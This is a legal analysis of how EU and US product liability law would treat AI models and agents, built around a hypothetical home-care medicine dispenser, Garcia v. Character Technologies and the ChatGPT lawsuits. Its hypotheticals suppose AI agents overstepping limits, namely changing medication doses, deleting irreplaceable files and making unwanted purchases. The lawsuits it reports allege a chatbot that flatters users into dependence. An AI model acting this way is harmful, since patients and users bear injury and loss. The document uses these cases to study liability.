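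The directive's text offers good support for treating the API model as a component. The definition covers intangible items that are only connected with a product, and software counts however the developer supplies it. Recital 13 mentions AI system providers after the word "including", as an example of software developers, so the list is not limited to them. The voice assistant is also a close match, since it is typically remote software that turns speech into commands for a device. The dispenser could not work out a dose without the API, which is very nearly how the directive defines a related service. Bertuzzi also thought courts could see AI models as related services.

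One reply from developers is that the drafters knew the difference between a model and a system, because recital 13 cites the AI Act, which treats them separately. The drafters could therefore have named model developers if they had wanted to include them. This argument is less persuasive because the omission may be an accident of timing. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, recounts that the European Commission proposed the new directive in September 2022, while general-purpose models entered the AI Act during that act's negotiation.

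A developer could also compare its API with internet access, which recital 17 excludes. Both are general services that thousands of businesses use for purposes the supplier does not know about. One heading in the German volume *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* describes liability for software as liability for services "through the back door", and a court that objects to this may want to interpret that liability narrowly. But the stated reason for excluding internet access is that it cannot be regarded as part of a product within the manufacturer's control. The home-care integrator chose a particular model, fine-tuned it and wrote instructions for it, so its connection to the model is much closer than a device's connection to whatever network it joins.

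The directive's wording gives developers one more technical argument. Article 8 makes the "manufacturer" of a defective component liable, and Article 4 defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product. A related service is a component but not a product, and Article 4 refers to its "provider". On a very literal reading, the provider of a related service might therefore not be liable under Article 8 at all. That would be an odd result, because lawmakers deliberately included such services. The patient can avoid the problem by arguing that the hosted model is software, and therefore both a product and a component of the dispenser.

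On balance, the patient has the stronger argument. Even if it failed, the patient could still claim against the integrator, because a dispenser that gives wrong doses is a defective product however the law classifies the model, and the integrator is liable for it. But the patient would lose a second defendant, probably the richer one, which would be serious if the integrator had gone bankrupt.

### Connection with the manufacturer's consent

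A product's manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if the component was connected to the product within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), the manufacturer has control if it connects the component or consents to someone else doing so. According to recital 18, merely making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or not forbidding a connection does not amount to consent. The home-care integrator had control because it connected the model.

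A harder case is the office agent that changed the dose on a woman's dispenser after her son told it to sort out her prescriptions. The dispenser company had not agreed to connect the agent to the dispenser, so the agent is not a component for which the company is liable. However, the agent is software, which makes it a product in its own right, and Recital 36 confirms that an injured person can sue the maker of such a product directly.

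The mother might also sue the dispenser's maker, arguing that its controls accepted a dangerous dose from any program that sent one. A court assessing a product's safety must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected with it. The AI Act's high-risk duties probably apply to nobody in this example, but the mother has two possible defendants under the Product Liability Directive. It is still arguable whether the agent was defective, because its provider had excluded medical uses. But foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and many people would give such a task to an office assistant.

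### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, not by what one buyer hoped for. They consider how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, what its intended users need and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. They expect more of products that carry an especially high risk of injury. Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a statement in the terms of use that AI can make mistakes would not protect the integrator. Releasing a better version does not prove that the old one was defective.

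A wrong dose from a medicine dispenser is an easy case. The deleted files are a harder one, because the claim may depend on what the patient asked for. If the patient asked the agent to clear out old documents, it may have done roughly what it was told, and the patient would have to argue that a safe agent asks before it destroys something irreplaceable. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor at Swansea, raised the general difficulty with Bertuzzi, asking what safety people can expect from a program that learns by itself.

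Under recital 32, a company that designs a product that can start to behave unexpectedly stays liable for the harm that follows. Pinsent Masons' *Revised EU product liability regime expands to AI software providers*, a law firm's guide, concludes that unpredictable conduct by an AI system will be no defence. This matters a great deal for agents, because customers buy them for their ability to find their own way to a goal. If an agent doubles a dose, the integrator cannot escape liability by showing that no engineer wrote an instruction to do so.

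But the recital follows a sentence about products that learn or acquire features after sale, and a developer could argue that a model with fixed weights does neither. This argument is stronger for a plain chatbot than for an agent that keeps notes on its user and gains new tools. A recital also cannot replace the article it explains, so the patient must still show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

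It is also hard to reconcile with one of the defences in Article 11, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge was such that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the company itself knew. For AI, much will depend on how broadly the court describes the defect. It is common knowledge that models sometimes behave unexpectedly, but it may have been impossible to discover that a particular model would misread a particular abbreviation on a label. Recital 32 favours the broader description, since it attaches responsibility to the decision to design a product that can behave unexpectedly. Member states may remove the defence for particular categories of product, but the German bill keeps it for software.

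Under recital 30, a court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a model version has the same weights, so the copies are more alike than physical products of the same design. A patient in Munich might therefore rely on a defect that someone proved in Lyon, provided that the instructions and tools around the model were also the same.

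### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Most patients could not do this on their own, because the companies hold the logs, the instructions and the test results. Article 9 therefore lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them. A defendant may have to compile new documents or present technical evidence in an understandable form. In the home-care case, the patient should request the dosing instructions, the record of which model version was running, the agent's log for that day and the tests the integrator ran after fine-tuning.

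The German government expects such requests in about a tenth of the country's roughly 10,000 product liability cases a year. In its bill, it estimates that each request will take a company 40 minutes and cost about €26. Reconstructing what an AI agent did across several model versions will take much longer, though the estimate may be fair for a simple product such as a toaster.

Article 10 requires a court to presume a defect in any of these situations:

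- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after an order.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that protects against the kind of harm that occurred. A missing log counts if the law required one.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

Once the defect is established, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is the kind that such a defect typically causes. If a dispenser released ten times the prescribed amount and an overdose followed, the court would probably presume both defect and causation without having to examine how neural networks work. The defendant can rebut both presumptions.

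Article 10(4) helps claimants in less obvious cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, they need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Under Recital 48, which mentions machine learning, they need not explain how the AI system works or why its workings make proof difficult. Christiane Wendehorst, a professor at the University of Vienna, told Bertuzzi that Article 10(4) was a "loose cannon" because nobody can predict how national courts will apply it. She expected it to matter most in the AI market.

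These presumptions help far more against the integrator than against the developer. An obvious malfunction of the dispenser shows that the dispenser is defective, but not whether the fault lay in the model, the fine-tuning or the dosing instructions. Bertuzzi points out that the AI Act widens the difference because it imposes much stricter safety duties on systems than on models. A developer might face a presumption if it hid a known limitation from its customers, but not if it published a poor summary of its training data, since the duty to publish one is unrelated to overdoses. The AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply to the dispenser until August 2028, so a patient harmed before then will have to rely on a breach of medical-device law.

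### The losses that count

Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health. It covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used exclusively for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data, but only if the data is not used for work at all. If a patient uses a laptop for both family photographs and invoices, damage to the laptop is recoverable, but the loss of a file used for both personal and work purposes is not. The EU excluded such files because covering them might have led to too many lawsuits (recital 22).

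The directive requires full compensation for the types of damage it lists. This includes resulting losses such as medical bills and lost income, as well as pain and suffering if national law allows. Januschewsky notes that the directive removes the €500 deduction that applied to property claims under the 1985 directive. National law cannot cap compensation. Compensation for lost data is the cost of restoring it, which is zero if the patient has a free backup.

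| Loss in the home-care case | Amount | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's health | €120,000 | Yes, as personal injury |
| The patient's private files | €2,000 | Yes, as data not used for work |
| Unwanted purchases | €15,000 | No, because only money was lost |
| The supplier's business | €900,000 | No, because the victim is a company and its loss is commercial |

The recoverable part is €122,000 of €1,037,000, or about 12 per cent.

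The claim for the purchases fails because they are pure economic loss, which recital 24 excludes when it stands alone. Coverage depends on what caused the loss. The directive would cover all of the €15,000 in wages a patient lost because the overdose kept them off work, but none of the same sum lost because the agent ordered the wrong things. Banks are not offering to cover such losses either. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses themselves.

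The supplier's claim would fail even if the supplier were a sole trader, and so a human being who can claim. The computers would still be property that the trader uses exclusively for work, the files on them would be business data, and the lost orders would be pure economic loss.

Victims can still claim these sums under other law, because the directive does not affect contract claims or fault liability. The patient might recover the €15,000 from whichever company sold the service, depending on the contract. The supplier has no contract with the integrator or the developer, so it would need a national fault rule that covers lost business. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the EU has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive and that its lawmakers are split over new rules.

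### Dividing the bill between developer and integrator

When a defective component makes a product defective, the patient can claim from the maker of the component or the maker of the product. Both makers are jointly and severally liable, so each owes the whole sum and the patient may collect it from whichever is easier to sue. A third party's mistake does not reduce their liability, so the integrator owes the patient €122,000 even if the care company's nurse ignored an alarm. The patient's own negligence, such as failing to install a safety update, can reduce what they owe.

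Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker, such as the model's developer, is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. If the integrator's system prompt confused milligrams with micrograms and the model followed it, the developer should not be liable on either ground. The prompt fits more naturally under "design" because, although an API customer in a sense sends it to the developer, it is addressed to the model and not to the developer's staff. If the model instead misread decimal commas in every product that used it, the defence would fail, and both the developer and the integrator would be liable.

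#### After fine-tuning

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Product-safety law may set the criteria for what counts as substantial. Where it doesn't, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. The home-care integrator's fine-tuning used too little compute to make it a model provider under the AI Act, but the Directive's test doesn't depend on compute, so turning a general model into one that sets doses could still be a substantial modification.

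The developer may not be able to rely on this. A company that sells fine-tuning as a feature has surely foreseen that customers will specialise its model, though perhaps not for medicine. More importantly, a modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it, so a developer whose licence permits fine-tuning may have accepted the change it later blames. A clause forbidding medical uses would help the developer if the integrator had ignored it.

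A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it did not affect. The drafters may have had refurbished machines in mind, where the old motor can be distinguished from the new casing. Fine-tuning can influence every answer a model gives, so a fine-tuned model may have no unaffected part. This makes little difference to the home-care integrator, which is the manufacturer of the whole agent anyway.

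#### After an update

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect was caused by software, a related service, a substantial modification or a missing safety update, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it is able to supply updates. If the developer replaces the hosted model and the dispenser then starts to miscalculate, neither the developer nor the integrator can argue that the agent worked properly when the patient bought it. The integrator is responsible for changes made through the connection because it agreed to that connection.

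The developer has a stronger defence when the weights are stored on an offline dispenser, because it can't update that copy and can argue that anything that went wrong later was outside its control. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, and a manufacturer is not liable if the owner fails to install one. But a manufacturer that could have fixed a dangerous vulnerability and didn't will be liable for the harm that follows.

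Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform complained to Bertuzzi that this idea of control ignores that software keeps changing and that its features depend on how people use it. The complaint has some merit. A developer that keeps the ability to patch its model, which is good for safety, also keeps the liability, while one that publishes the weights and has no further involvement can avoid some of it. The dependence on use is less of a problem, because the component maker's defence already protects a developer from liability for an integrator's bad design.

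#### Settling up afterwards

A contract cannot limit the compensation an injured person receives. How the companies split that compensation depends on national law and their contract. Under section 15 of the German bill, each company's share depends mainly on which of them predominantly caused the damage. If a court attributed three quarters of the damage to the model, an integrator that had paid the patient €122,000 could recover €91,500 from the developer.

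Developers may try to remove that right in their licences. Article 12(2) recognises such a waiver when the software component comes from a micro or small enterprise, which in EU terms means fewer than 50 staff. A company that can train a model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is unlikely to be that small. The directive does not expressly forbid larger companies from agreeing to such waivers, so whether theirs are valid seems to depend on national contract law. Bertuzzi thought waivers might become standard in the industry, leaving small integrators to pay for the defects of much larger suppliers. An integrator should check the licence for such a clause before signing, and insure itself if it can't negotiate the clause away.

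### Free and open-source models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model under an open licence and the integrator builds it into the dispenser, the patient can sue the integrator for a defect in the model but not the university. The integrator cannot pass the cost on to the university under the directive either.

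Software supplied free of charge can still fall outside the exemption, because the supply may be commercial. Recital 14 treats it as commercial if the software is supplied in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. A large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service would also have trouble showing that it acted outside its business. It is also unclear whether a model with public weights counts as open-source. The recital describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute, but many developers publish weights while withholding the training code and data, or restrict certain uses in the licence. Unlike the AI Act, the directive keeps its exemption for the most capable models. A non-profit developer of a very powerful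 open model could therefore have systemic-risk duties under the AI Act but owe an injured patient no compensation under the directive.

### Agents that were never for sale

A company can be liable for a product it never sells. Article 4's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and the directive applies once the company puts the product into service, meaning first uses it in the EU in the course of a business. If a developer in Paris uses its own unreleased agent to manage its offices, and the agent wipes a neighbour's private files, the neighbour may have a claim.

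If the developer instead runs the agent in California, it has neither supplied the product in the EU nor used it there, unless a court decides that an agent is "used" wherever its actions take effect. Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) says that responsibility for harm during testing has become part of the European debate about liability. As the directive stands, if an experimental American agent destroys the data of someone in Europe, that person would probably have to prove fault under national law.

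## Suing over an AI model in the United States: product, service or component

The United States has no national counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive. An American patient who was given the wrong dose would sue under state law, which judges have largely developed case by case. Judges often draw on the Restatements, summaries of that law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement does not bind courts until a state adopts it, and states differ in which parts they follow.

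Strict liability is available only if the home-care agent is a product, not a service. To hold the model's developer strictly liable, the patient must also treat the model as a component and meet a separate test for component suppliers.

### What American courts call a product

Section 19(a) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough. Software therefore has to qualify by analogy. The analogy is easy for a program inside a medicine dispenser, which reaches the patient as part of a machine, and harder for a chatbot opened in a browser.

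Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They have also refused to treat ideas as products. In *James v. Meow Media*, the plaintiffs blamed a killer's actions on video games, films and internet material. A federal appeals court accepted that a cassette could be a product but held that the ideas on it were not. The EU's Court of Justice made much the same distinction in *Krone*, the case about the horseradish column.

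Courts have classified apps differently because apps have both a working mechanism and content. A man hit by a Lyft driver argued that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that the app was a product because his claim concerned a defect in the app and not any idea in it. In 2023 a California state court called Facebook a service because it connects people. The same year, a federal judge in California declined to classify social media platforms as a whole and examined their features one at a time.

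### When a component supplier is liable

Under Section 5 of the same Restatement, an injured person can hold the supplier of a component liable in two ways. The first is to prove that the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The second, available even if the component was not defective, is to prove that the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the design of the finished product, that the integration made the product defective, and that this defect caused the harm.

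Without this limit, a company that makes good electrical switches would have to inspect the wiring of every appliance that contains one. The limit does not protect a supplier that helped design the appliance, because that supplier could have noticed any bad wiring.

The threshold for participation is fairly high. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls*, a company had designed car seats with the car maker Saturn. A federal court in Florida held that this was not substantial participation in integrating the seats into the car, because most components are designed to work inside a finished product. Under the Restatement's commentary, technical advice about a component is not enough by itself, but helping to change the finished product so that it will accept the component can be.

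### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading American ruling on these questions for generative AI is the May 2025 decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking with chatbots on Character A.I., an app whose characters imitate fictional people, celebrities and therapists. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed one of her claims and let the rest proceed.

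At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Nobody had yet proved anything about the app or Google.

#### The app as a product

Garcia complained about the app's content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and about its design. The app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism and gave users no way to exclude indecent material. Its characters also used human mannerisms, including stuttering and a display that imitated typing.

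The Florida court held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) regard the ruling as part of a wider shift among courts from thinking of software as a service to thinking of it as a product. But the ruling concerned a finished app, and the model entered the case only as a possible component. The court did not hold that a language model is a product when its developer supplies it alone.

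#### Google as a component maker

The founders of Character Technologies had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier language model. According to the complaint, they wanted to release it in 2021, Google refused on safety and fairness grounds, and they left that November to start their own company. In 2024 Google rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to their model.

That history alone would not make Google a component maker. The court said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. The judge cited a case in which a generic drug maker had copied the labels of brand-name companies, which did not make those companies suppliers of part of the generic drug.

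Garcia's allegations went further, and the court relied on these:

- Google had invented and first built the model underlying Character A.I., and had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development.
- It had provided the cloud computing and specialised chips that ran the model, without which the app "wouldn't be a product".
- The human-like character of the language model, once built into the app, made the app defective and caused the death.

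The judge found that this "considerable level of involvement", if true, supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in the integration. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

The court also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Her evidence of knowledge was Google's research into the dangers of its models. If a developer studies its model's weaknesses and then licenses the model anyway, a plaintiff may later use the study to show what the developer knew.

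#### Whether the output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim. They relied on users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The court allowed the company to invoke its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The judge drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in an earlier Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners let a language model decide which posts are hateful.

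The judge later refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties settled in 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective or what Google had contributed, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Other courts may find the order persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### Goldman's objections

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, criticized nearly every part of the order in a post on his blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He objected that the component ruling seemed to make any developer strictly liable for whatever goes wrong in someone else's product. He argued that developers would then stop letting outsiders build on their models, which would make an already concentrated industry more concentrated.

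Section 5 does not go that far, because a developer that only sells access to its model is liable only if the model itself is defective or the developer took part in the integration. The court's examples, the copied drug labels and the jointly designed car seats, both limit liability. Goldman's worry is justified on one point, though, because the judge counted supplying cloud computing as participation. Cloud companies rent chips to thousands of customers without knowing how those customers' apps behave, so a later court would have good reason to require something closer to design work.

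Goldman also wants courts to hold that intangible things are never products. This rule would be easy to apply, but it is hard to reconcile with section 19(a), which expressly leaves room for electricity. Electricity is a poor comparison for a chatbot, because text does not injure people directly as electricity does, but it is a much better comparison for an agent that opens a valve. Goldman's rule might also take away a patient's claim if the same dosing software were moved from a chip in the dispenser to a remote server, even though the patient would swallow the same pills.

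Goldman's criticism of the line between an app's defects and its ideas is stronger. He argues that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He is right about the characters' stuttering, which consists of words on a screen and could be either design or expression. His argument is less convincing about the missing age check, which Garcia could describe without quoting any conversations. A workable test might be whether the complaint would stand whatever the characters had said. A complaint that a dispenser had no upper limit on doses would meet that test, because it involves no dispute about ideas.

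Goldman adds that design choices are themselves protected expression, and that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks because the government may not require them. The US Supreme Court weakened the second argument in June 2025, a month after the order, when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their visitors' ages. The government may therefore require age checks in some cases, though not necessarily from every chatbot. The first argument remains open, and Goldman can cite *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a court in Illinois rejected, on free-speech grounds, claims about the allegedly addictive game platform Roblox.

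Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong about whether a language model's words are speech, and that the only real question is who is speaking. A later court may well agree with him. That would help a chatbot company much more than the home-care integrator, because a command for a pump to release ten milligrams does not express an idea to anyone. It would not end every claim against chatbot companies either, since people can already be liable for words that defraud or defame.

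Finally, Goldman points out that the judge inferred Google's knowledge from its 2021 decision without considering what Google or Character Technologies had fixed since. The judge did so because of the stage of the case. Google could have presented evidence of fixes later, but the case settled first.

### Where the ChatGPT cases stand

Goldman predicted that the order would encourage more lawsuits, and many have followed. The largest group is in California, where state courts can bring similar cases before one judge. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court approved this for 12 cases on 3 February and paused them until the new judge was in place. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT fostered psychological dependence through features such as persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and excessive agreement with the user. Their lawyers had proposed the title "ChatGPT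 Psychological Harm Litigation". The official title includes "product liability", but it does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service".

By July there were about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge the number could reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December there were 33, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still in dispute (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

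Both sides can draw arguments from California law. Its product liability doctrine covers tangible products, not services, but courts are considering whether to extend it to features of social media platforms. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* supports the extension and points to a March 2026 verdict that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features. OpenAI may have a further defence in Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from many claims over other people's content.

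A federal case in San Francisco concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI argued that the case should not proceed alongside a state lawsuit over the same deaths. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let it proceed (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*) because the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling concerned overlapping lawsuits and is not a precedent for calling ChatGPT a product.

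Other plaintiffs did not use ChatGPT themselves but were hurt by someone who had. Victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and their families filed seven federal suits in April 2026. They claim that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter, and that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting her to the authorities after flagging her account (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI could raise that defence whether the court treated ChatGPT as a product, a service or a component, because the defence concerns what OpenAI could foresee and whom it had to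 protect.

Plaintiffs can also avoid the dispute over whether an AI model is a product. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT gave legal help to a woman with whom the insurer had already settled a claim. The insurer treats ChatGPT as providing a service, in effect practising law without a licence. This approach suits the insurer's loss, since it spent money on lawyers and nobody was injured.

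Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. A seller can mislead customers in this way about either a product or a service. Iowa's suit includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which could matter for harm caused by agents that were never on sale.

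Calling an AI model a service would not end a private claim either. In *Garcia*, the court allowed the negligence claims to continue because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. But a patient hurt by a service would have the harder job of proving what a careful company would have done.

### The home-care agent under section 5

Suppose the overdose happens in a state whose courts follow section 5. The dispenser is a machine, so the patient should have little trouble showing that it is a product and suing the integrator. Whether the developer is also liable depends on the cause of the error and on how closely the developer worked with the integrator.

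In one version, the developer sells plain API access. The integrator gets the same model, documentation and automated fine-tuning tool as every other customer, and nobody at the developer knows about the dispenser. The developer is then liable only if the model itself is defective. As in Europe, it would not be liable for a mistake in the integrator's instructions, but it would be liable for a model that misreads decimal commas everywhere, provided that the court accepts a hosted model as a component. The developer is more involved than the maker of a switch, because it runs the model on its own servers for every request, but it offers the same service to everyone. In its discussion of aiding and abetting, the *Garcia* court stressed that Google had tailored its services to one customer.

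In the other version, the developer sends engineers to help tune the agent. They select care records for fine-tuning, rewrite the dosing instructions and test the results on the dispenser. The engineers are shaping how the finished product behaves, which goes well beyond giving advice about a component. If their work makes the agent omit the units from some prescriptions, the developer is probably liable even though its general model works well for everyone else.

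| Cause of the overdose | Developer sells plain API access | Developer helps tune the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads decimal commas in every product | Liable for a defective component | Liable for a defective component |
| Fine-tuning on care records makes the agent drop units | Probably not liable | Probably liable for participating |
| The integrator alone writes a faulty instruction | Not liable | Open to dispute |
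| A valve in the dispenser sticks | Not liable | Not liable |

The case is disputed because the test in section 5 is whether the supplier took part in the integration and whether the integration made the product defective. The section does not expressly require the supplier's own contribution to be faulty. A patient could argue that engineers who tested the whole agent should have caught the integrator's mistake. The developer would reply that it worked on the training data and never saw the instruction. The outcome would probably depend on a written record of who approved each part of the agent.

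Section 5 also gives developers a reason not to help integrators. A patient is safer if the developer, which knows its model's weaknesses best, helps the integrator work around them, but that help exposes the developer to liability. A cautious developer might therefore provide only documentation. This effect should not be exaggerated, because a developer can charge for the extra risk, insure against it, ask the integrator to cover any losses, or reduce the risk by doing the work well.

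The patient will often have to identify a safer design that the company could reasonably have adopted. The National Law Review suggests that this may be difficult for language models, because nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming. For the dispenser, the safer design could be a few lines of ordinary code outside the model that refuse any dose it requests above the prescribed maximum.

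Section 5 covers harm to people and property, so the patient could claim the €120,000 for the injury. Recovery of the €2,000 for the lost files depends on whether the state treats data as property. The unwanted purchases and the supplier's lost business are pure economic loss and would normally fall outside product liability, as they do in Europe.

### Three bills

Lawmakers have proposed statutes to settle questions the courts have left open. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) and the Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026) followed. All three are bills, so courts cannot apply them unless they pass, and their wording may change before then.

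All three bills define a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, for their own use or someone else's. The home-care integrator designed the agent, so it is a developer. The company that trained the model is also a developer if the model counts as an AI system. The model seems likely to count under the Senate bill, whose definition includes any software that can make predictions or decisions using machine learning. The state bills cover only generative and "high-impact" systems, but those include systems in medical devices. The Illinois bill exempts people who use an open-source system without substantially modifying it.

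| | AI LEAD Act | Illinois bill | Vermont bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of a developer's liability | Carelessness, broken warranty or strict liability for a dangerous defect | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| When a deployer is liable as a developer | It makes a substantial modification or intentionally misuses the system against its intended use | It makes a material and substantial change or intentionally misuses the system against an express warranty | Same as Illinois |
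| Who is too small to be a deployer | No exemption | Individuals, and businesses with fewer than 20 employees or 10,000 users | Same as Illinois |
| Limits on contracts | Bans waivers of rights and unreasonable limits on liability | None | None |

The Senate bill would help the patient most, because it would make developers strictly liable nationwide without a dispute over whether the agent is a product or a service. The state bills would create only a fault-based claim. The patient could also sue under a state's existing product liability law, but would then have to argue that the agent is a product.

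Parts of the state bills need redrafting. The Illinois bill joins its three grounds of liability with "and", where the Vermont bill uses "or", so a court reading the Illinois bill literally might require the injured person to prove bad design, bad warnings and a broken warranty. In a design case, both bills would require the injured person to prove that the developer had accounted for foreseeable unintended uses, which is surely the opposite of what the drafters meant.

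#### The care company's position

The care company used the agent as the integrator intended, so none of the bills would treat it as a developer. With fewer than 10,000 patients, it would not be a deployer in Illinois or Vermont either. But under the Senate bill, a deployer can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. If a foreign integrator disappeared, the patient could claim from the care company, which could then try to recover the money from the integrator. If the developer is present and able to pay, the court must dismiss the care company unless it is liable for its own conduct.

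This would protect patients well, but it could be hard on a small care company with no practical way to inspect the software. It would at least give the company a strong reason to check its supplier's finances and insurance before signing.

#### What contracts may not exclude

The Senate bill bars a developer from using its contract with a deployer, or its terms and conditions, to waive rights, dictate a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm from the system. Such a clause would be unenforceable. The integrator is the agent's developer, but it is also a deployer of the model because it operates the model for its customers. It could therefore rely on this rule against the model's developer.

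The rule would go further than the EU directive, which largely leaves such clauses between businesses to national law. It would invalidate only unreasonable limits, so businesses could still negotiate. Neither state bill has a comparable rule, so an integrator in Illinois or Vermont could have to pay the patient even though it had signed away its claim against the developer.

#### Lost money

All three bills define harm to include financial injury, so under the Senate bill the patient could add the €15,000 in unwanted purchases to the claim. If the files count as property, the patient could claim €137,000 for the injury, files and purchases together, or about 13 per cent of the total loss.

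The supplier's claim for €900,000 is less certain. The Senate bill refers to harm to businesses, and its definition of "claimant" includes companies. But the clause that creates the right to sue mentions only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Unless Congress corrects this, a supplier that is a company may have no right to sue for a harm that the law recognises. The Illinois bill has no such clause and expressly addresses harm to businesses, so the supplier would have a better chance there, although it would have to prove that the developer was careless.

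## When a model supplier claims to be a platform

A company sued over an AI model may argue that it only runs a platform and that whatever caused the harm came from someone else. If the court agrees, the case can end before anyone examines whether the model was defective or the company was careless. The argument is strongest in the United States because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 to protect websites that carry their users' posts. The EU has a narrower equivalent in the Digital Services Act (DSA).

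### Section 230

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a man defames his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but not Meta, Facebook's owner.

The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. One post can therefore have several providers, and a service loses its protection for a post if it contributes materially to what makes the post unlawful. For example, a service would lose protection for adding the false accusation to a libelous post, but not for correcting the post's spelling.

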